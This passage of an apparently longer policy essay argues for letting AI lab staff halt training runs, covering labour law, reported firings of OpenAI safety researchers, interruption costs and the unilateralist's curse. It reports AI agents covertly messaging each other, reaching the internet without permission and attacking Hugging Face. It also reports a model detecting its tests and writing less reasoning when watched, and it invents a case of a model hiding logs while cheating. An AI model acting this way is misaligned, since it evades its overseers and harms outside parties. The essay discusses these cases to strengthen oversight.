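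The dispute also has to concern the employees' own interests as employees. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against nursing-home staff who had called a state hotline because residents were suffering in the heat, deciding that they had acted for the residents and not over their own working conditions. Three years later it protected a hospital nurse who had publicly criticized staffing levels, because short staffing affected the nurses' own work as well as their patients. An AI employee who protests that a model could kill thousands of strangers is in much the same position as the nursing-home staff, while one who protests that the safety team is too small to answer alerts at night has a better case.

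Alexander recognizes this limit and lists safety issues that are also workplace issues, including staffing and protection for whistleblowers. His most promising example is the automation of AI research, because it threatens researchers' jobs and so might also concern colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe.

Alexander also considers the reply that a disaster that killed everyone would harm working conditions. He thinks this would fail because the law would count such a disaster only if it harmed working conditions more than it harmed everything else. The Supreme Court's test is less precise. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), it held that employees may campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, but that the connection to their interests as employees can become too weak for the law to protect them. Alexander's conclusion is probably still right, since AI staff share the danger of extinction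 with everyone else. Employees would have a stronger argument if a model were attacking their own accounts or offices.

Legal protection also depends on how employees refuse. The Board generally doesn't protect a partial strike, in which people refuse some of their duties but stay at work and keep drawing pay. The law would probably protect Lena's team if they walked out over night staffing, but probably not if they refused only the dangerous run and kept working on everything else, even though that would be less disruptive and much closer to what they wanted. They would be in an even weaker legal position if they seized the controls. In 1939 the Supreme Court allowed a metal company to dismiss workers who had occupied its buildings, even though the company had broken labour law first.

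Strikers whom a company has permanently replaced remain its employees. If they unconditionally offer to return, they are entitled to suitable vacancies as these arise, unless they have found equivalent work elsewhere. Alexander makes the law sound harsher than it is when he writes that a company can replace strikers and then fire them because their jobs are filled.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their former colleagues then reportedly became afraid to speak. None of the three had halted any work, but the case shows how hard it can be to tell punishment for speaking up from ordinary discipline.

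The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators were interested in messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research nonprofit Redwood Research, and found that some of the chats were set to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

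OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

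The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and each gives a different account of what they were told:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes, he wrote that the company cited the way he communicated with METR and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added.
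- Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal that companies keep their models' reasoning visible. He said he had removed company secrets from it and had permission to discuss it with him.
- Wang said the company cited repeated access to an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove that access, and had reported it at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

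Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. The spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three researchers after an investigation and that Korbak and Balesni had dealt with outside safety researchers. OpenAI has not published evidence that any of the three leaked a secret, and they haven't proved that their safety work was the real reason they were fired. In Alexander's own judgement, the accusations "now seem to be false". According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's past conduct, which is a reason for suspicion but can't show what happened this time.

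On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask what the three people it fired had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offence. They also asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

SB 53 might protect some, but not all, of what the researchers did. Balesni said he had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, the kind of people a covered employee may report to. He would still have to show that he was disclosing a specific and substantial danger, and a court might see the proposal as part of an ordinary research debate. Greenblatt and METR aren't on the law's list of recipients. If OpenAI fired Korbak only for how he spoke to METR, he could have no claim under that part of the law even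 if he did nothing wrong.

The same gap affects the outside assessors AI companies are now bringing in. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee may therefore take a risk by talking to an assessor and never see the warning published. The three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside groups. Anthropic has come closer to this by telling its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models.

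### Scarcity as protection

Alexander relies more on the scarcity of top researchers than on labour law, and expects that firing dozens of them would cause a public scandal. The October dismissals test this only partly, because OpenAI fired three people and might have hesitated to fire thirty. Still, the three had been central to some of its best-known safety work, and it fired them despite the predictable publicity. Someone who finds a danger at night is also usually alone, and even a dozen colleagues can help her only if they are willing to risk their jobs.

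High pay can also make an employee easier to threaten, because much of it comes as shares earned gradually. If a company grants an employee $5 million in shares over four years and fires her after one, she loses $3.75 million. The maximum state penalty for retaliation would be less than 0.3 percent of that loss. Shares she has already earned may also be at risk. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. The company dropped those terms after the reports.

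Dismissal may also threaten a visa holder's right to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers in the United States, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A well-known researcher could probably get an offer in that time, but a new graduate might not. A retaliation case would almost certainly take longer than 60 days.

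Even a researcher whose scarce skills get her a better-paid job the following week loses access to the model she was worried about. She can no longer read its training records or tell whether the company fixed the problem, and her duty of confidentiality may prevent her from describing the problem to her new colleagues.

Under SB 53, a covered employee who alleges retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights. If the court grants the order, it stays in force during an appeal. An order to take Lena back could return her to the company while the model was still in training, which a rival's job offer could not do, though the company might give her different work.

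## Whether AI development is enough like hazardous industry for the model to carry over

Since no American law expressly protects an engineer who halts a colleague's training run, she would need a company willing to borrow stop-work authority from industry. The argument for borrowing it has four premises:

1. People close to the work often see a danger before managers do.
2. They can recognize it in time to act.
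3. A stop is cheap and easy to reverse.
4. Stopping the work reduces the danger.

All four hold for a trench without supports. The labourer can see the bare walls, a stop delays work by a few hours, and the trench can't bury anybody once everyone has climbed out. In AI development, a short stop is cheaper than in most industries, but the danger is harder to see and may continue elsewhere after the work stops.

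### Seeing the danger first

The best evidence that AI staff can notice a danger early comes from the months before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note in Artifactory, a service that supplied the models with software packages. In many of these experiments, OpenAI hadn't given the agents any way to communicate. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using this improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

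The leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know the message board existed. Their staff rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to wipe the board, and testing resumed. On 8 July agents got back onto the internet and set up a new board, and within days they were breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered what they were doing after a security alert on 19 July, about seven weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

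One objection is that people can't watch a modern training run. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection trained its Beam model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in about four weeks. Reading them all in that time would take more than 7,000 people, each reading one attempt a minute for eight hours a day. Some patterns also don't appear in any single attempt. OpenAI searched its training records afterwards with automated monitors, and only then found that its model had tampered with its surroundings more and more often as training went on.

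Most monitoring therefore has to be automated. But automated monitors work best on behaviour that somebody has thought to look for, and OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the attack. People can notice something that doesn't fit any category, as the team did in May. Different people may also see different evidence. An engineer who maintains a package server sees strange files, a security analyst sees strange logins, and neither may know that a researcher has seen a strange jump in test scores. The right to halt a run should therefore extend to staff outside the team training the model. A halt would also give these people a reason to compare what they have seen.

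OpenAI doesn't report that anyone on the May team wanted to stop the run. Its account suggests that nobody connected the separate pieces of information, so the authority to stop might have made no difference, as on the Deepwater Horizon.

### Recognizing it in time

A note about a missing file doesn't look like the start of a cyberattack, and experts can disagree even about much more dramatic signs. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that several outside safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether it had.

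A model's behaviour can also make warning signs harder to read. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes safety tests in which OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can detect the test. By Rodriguez's account, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. People can interpret such a result as a reason to stop or as a failure to find anything wrong.

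A halt would hardly ever happen if it required agreement that a model was dangerous. A better rule would require a halt after events that people can recognize without agreeing on what they mean. A reactor operator has to begin shutting down when a pump has been broken for too long, whether or not anyone expects an accident. Similar triggers for a training run might include a model reaching a network that its developers had closed to it, or agents exchanging messages when nobody had enabled communication. Both had happened at OpenAI by the end of May.

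A fixed list will miss new kinds of trouble, so staff also need to be able to stop a run when they can't explain what it is doing. That will cause many false stops, because researchers see unexplained results all the time. Suppose a company's staff notice 200 oddities a month that seem serious enough to stop a run, and one of them is dangerous. They would call 199 false stops to catch it, which is reasonable only if each stop causes very little disruption. And if a model hides a problem so well that nobody notices anything odd, the right to stop a run won't help.

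### What it costs to interrupt a run

Training runs break down so often that developers have had to limit how much time each interruption wastes. Meta's Llama 3 is an older but well-documented example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, in 54 days, or nearly nine a day. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of that time on useful training. Reflection's main training run for Beam, on 6,144 GPUs (the specialized chips that do the computing), recovered from interruptions 103 times in 21.9 days.

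A training run resumes from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model that also records its place in the training data and the settings that control how the weights change. After an interruption, Reflection's system typically took 5.5 minutes to detect the fault, clear the old job and schedule a new one, and another 4.2 minutes to start it. The chips then took most of an hour to return to nearly full speed, so a typical restart lasted about an hour in total.

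An unplanned failure also destroys any progress since the last checkpoint. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a run on 504 GPUs, found that 23 abnormal stops lost an average of 0.98 hours each. Saving a checkpoint took 18 to 32 seconds, so someone who halts a run deliberately can usually save first and lose almost no progress.

In an emergency there may be no time to save, so the loss depends on how often the system saves. If a save takes δ and failures occur every M on average, a standard formula puts the best interval between saves at

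T = √(2δM).

The 504-GPU run failed about every 56 hours. If each save takes 18 to 32 seconds, the formula gives an interval of 45 to 60 minutes between saves. An emergency stop at a random moment would lose 22 to 30 minutes of training on average, which is a small loss when the stop cuts off a model that may be attacking someone.

*Checkmate* (2025) estimates that the 419 unexpected failures in Llama 3's training, which ran on roughly 16,000 GPUs, wasted up to $15 million of computing at Google Cloud prices, an average of at most about $36,000 per failure.

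A stop costs more the longer the chips sit idle. If a company pays $5 an hour for each GPU in a run the size of Beam's, a two-hour stop plus an hour lost to the restart would cost about $92,000. A 30-day stop would cost about $22 million if the chips sat idle, but the company could use them for other work. Reflection used its cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days in the middle of Beam's training. When OpenAI held back its largest run in August, smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune.

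The bigger expense is often finding out what went wrong and fixing it. OpenAI said the stricter security it introduced after the July attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". During its 11-day pause in September, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the training environment. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed. A company that never stopped would have avoided these repair costs only by leaving the flaws in place.

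Resuming from the latest checkpoint doesn't always undo the damage, because that checkpoint may contain the problem. If a model began learning to cheat three days before anyone noticed, the team may have to return to a checkpoint from before then and lose three days of training.

Pausing a training run mainly wastes computing time, unless the pause lasts long enough to delay a release. When a release is delayed, the model is already finished, so the chips can move to other work and staff can keep testing the model. But customers have to wait, and as Rodriguez points out, every week of delay gives rivals a chance to release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers.

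A company that wrongly delays a release can publish the model a week later, but one that wrongly goes ahead may be unable to recall the model, or may withdraw it only after it has caused harm. The power to delay a release for a few days would therefore be valuable. Fewer people should probably have it than have the power to interrupt a run for two hours, because each day of delay costs the company more and there is usually time to consult someone.

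### Rivals and copies

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because if one AI company stops, its competitors may carry on and build the same thing. Someone who orders workers out of a dangerous trench doesn't have to worry that a rival firm will dig it instead.

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies acknowledged this problem in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026 (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories say that AI companies may soon automate AI research, so that models improve faster than people can understand or control them. In their view, society might then need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

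The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. A count that thezvi quotes suggests that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. The count took the number of employees from LinkedIn, so these shares are rough.

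Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, because it scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows down and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by slowing down.

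The tools in the letter are meant to change that, since a company might agree to slow down if it could check that its rivals were doing the same. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that don't trust each other. They also propose deciding in advance what level of automated research would be too dangerous, and then encouraging companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. But they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks.

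Some people also fear that if American companies slowed down, China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than it sounds. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones by release date, and would be further behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on development would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This reassurance applies only if American companies slow down together, so it doesn't help a single company that stops while its American competitors continue.

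But most stops under a halt right would last for hours and concern one experiment, and the case for them doesn't depend on the whole field slowing down. If OpenAI had stopped its agents on 10 July, they would not have broken into Hugging Face's servers the next day. Stopping them would have been worthwhile whatever Anthropic or a Chinese company was working on at the time, because the danger came from that experiment and its security flaws.

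A short stop also does very little harm to a company's competitive position. If a company is one month ahead of its nearest rival, its lead is about 720 hours, and a three-hour stop uses up 0.4 percent of that. Stopping might even save time, since OpenAI lost far more time to the pauses and repairs after the July attack than it would have lost by investigating in May.

So the premise holds for accidents that an experiment could cause directly, but it is much weaker for the danger that AI as a whole will become too powerful to control. An engineer who thinks nobody should build the next generation of models can't prevent that by halting her employer's training run, because another company could still build them.

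Another difficulty is that stopping a training run doesn't stop colleagues from using an earlier copy of the model, so a halt may have to cover internal use too. OpenAI's September pause covered internal use, and after the July attack the company deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. Nobody can restrict a model this way once its weights are public, so a halt must come before publication to be useful.

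### The unilateralist's curse

A halt right may also be too easy to use if hundreds of people have it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine what happens when each member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide it would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so the country with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them.

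Nobody in the example has to be selfish, reckless or biased. Suppose that an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each person estimates V with a random, independent error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. The chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one is

p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of N people does so is

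P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 percent chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50 percent with four people and 97 percent with twenty. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

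The same reasoning applies when any one person can block something good, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. The person with the most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome. A right to halt a training run is a power of this kind. If 300 people have it, the run continues only as long as the most worried of them is willing to let it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The members of the group can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. Each can become more cautious about acting alone, by considering whether everyone else's disagreement means their own estimate is wrong. Or they can agree to hand over the decision, for example to an existing institution or a majority vote. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias.

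None of these remedies works well if the engineer has to apply it before she stops the run. Talking to everyone first takes too long in an emergency. Giving weight to her colleagues' silence makes sense only if they have seen what she has seen, and they may be quiet because each is waiting for somebody else to speak. A vote also takes too long, and it counts the opinions of colleagues who may not have seen what she has.

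Bostrom and colleagues note, as an objection to their own argument, that history seems to contain many people who were right to act alone. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main criticism. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better. They add that if something else already discourages people from acting alone, the unilateralist's curse may bring a group closer to the right amount of independent action.

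Their second answer fits stop-work authority well. The RAD Group's survey suggests that workers in industry usually hesitate too much. If AI staff are similar, a company should worry more about missed stops than about false ones. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the curse is avoidable, because people who know about it can allow for it. But a company shouldn't rely on 300 busy employees to make that adjustment correctly.

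The curse also applies across companies. If five developers can each start a dangerous training run and each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. A right to halt work at one company doesn't stop the other four, which is a good argument for the tools that "Pacing the Frontier" requests.

### Why the length of a stop matters more than the number of people

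Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the action, though the group still wastes resources on undoing mistakes, and members who disagree may keep reversing each other's actions. The curse therefore matters less for a training run the faster the company can correct a mistaken stop.

Suppose that each of 300 people has an independent 0.5 percent chance of calling a false stop during a training run. The chance that nobody does is 0.995^300, or about 22 percent, so the chance of at least one false stop is

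1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%.

The expected number of false stops is only 300 × 0.005 = 1.5. The company can therefore expect to lose three hours if each stop lasts two hours, or about six weeks if each lasts a month.

| People with the power | Chance of at least one false stop | Expected false stops | Time lost if each lasts two hours | Time lost if each lasts 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14% | 0.15 | 18 minutes | 4.5 days |
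| 300 | 78% | 1.5 | 3 hours | 45 days |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 15 | 30 hours | 450 days |

(These figures assume that stops don't overlap, and leave out the hour or so that each restart might cost.)

The expected time lost to false stops is the number of people who can stop work, times the chance that each calls a false stop, times the length of a stop. A company that gave 3,000 people this power but kept stops to two hours would therefore lose less time than one that gave it to 30 people and let each stop last a month. The length of a stop can vary much more than the number of people. A month is 360 times as long as two hours, and few companies could cut the number of people by a similar factor.

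Letting fewer people stop work also makes the company more likely to miss a real danger. Suppose only three of the 300 are able to notice it. If the company gives the power to 30 people chosen at random, there is a 73 percent chance that none of the three will have it. A company would choose more carefully, but it can't know in advance who will notice the next problem. Shortening false stops doesn't have this drawback, provided that work stays halted when the danger is real.

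A demanding rule for restarting can greatly increase the time lost to false stops. Suppose the 300 people call 1.5 false stops on average, and nine in ten of these end after two hours. The tenth lasts 30 days because the rule requires proof that the model is safe and nobody can supply it. The expected loss is then about 111 hours, nearly all of it from the long stops, compared with three hours if every stop ended after two.

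A rule that makes restarting too easy causes the opposite problem. If every run restarted automatically after two hours, dangerous runs would restart too. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July, when testing resumed after repairs had fixed the outage but before anyone understood what the agents had been doing. A sensible rule would end a stop quickly when someone finds a harmless explanation and pass the decision to more senior people when nobody does. It would also require new evidence from anyone who wanted to halt the run again for the same reason, so that the run isn't stopped and restarted repeatedly.

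In practice, false stops wouldn't be independent, because one strange result might alarm twenty people at once. But all twenty would be asking for the same stop, so the company would lose about as much time as if one person had called it.

### An illustration: unexplained behaviour in a training run

In this invented example, an engineer who maintains the computers for a reinforcement learning run checks the records at four in the afternoon and sees that the model's scores on programming tasks jumped overnight. The logs of many of its successful attempts have gaps of a few seconds. The monitoring system hasn't raised an alert.

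Log entries may be missing because the logging software is overloaded, or because the model has learned to hide what it does while it cheats. The second explanation is unlikely but not absurd. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

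The company's halt rule answers the six questions as follows:

1. *Who may stop the work?* Any technical employee who can see the run's records. The engineer doesn't need to ask her manager or the leader of the run.
2. *On what grounds?* She can't explain what she sees, and one plausible explanation is that the model is evading its monitors. She doesn't have to think that explanation is likely.
3. *What stops?* The system saves a checkpoint and pauses the run. It also blocks internal use of recent copies of the model. Other runs continue.
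4. *What happens next?* An investigator from outside the team has two hours to look for the cause, with help from the engineer and a member of the team. They repeat some of the attempts on an isolated computer with a second, separate logging system.
5. *Who may restart the work?* If they find a harmless cause, the investigator and the engineer agree in writing to restart. If they don't, the run stays paused, and the decision goes to a senior safety reviewer and a representative elected by the staff, who look at the evidence every day. The leader of the run can argue for a restart but can't order one.
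6. *What protects the person who stopped it?* The company has promised in writing that an honest stop won't affect anyone's pay, appraisal or access, even if it was a mistake. It also extends the team's deadline by the time lost, so that colleagues have less reason to resent her.

Suppose the logging software was at fault. At the prices assumed earlier, the false stop cost about $92,000, and the team now knows that its logs were incomplete. The stop was still worth calling if there had been more than about a 1 in 540 chance that the model was hiding its actions and would cause $50 million of damage. The engineer didn't have to work that out before calling the stop, because the company had already done so when it wrote the rule.

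If the investigators find that the model was hiding its actions, they can't resume from the checkpoint they saved that afternoon, because that copy has learned to hide them too. The team goes back to a copy from before the scores jumped, repairs the logging system and repeats about a day of training. The reviewer and the representative then decide whether the repair is good enough. If they disagree, the run stays paused, which could cost the company far more than the original stop. The company should therefore decide, before it adopts the rule, who settles that disagreement, and give that person enough time and access to examine the evidence.
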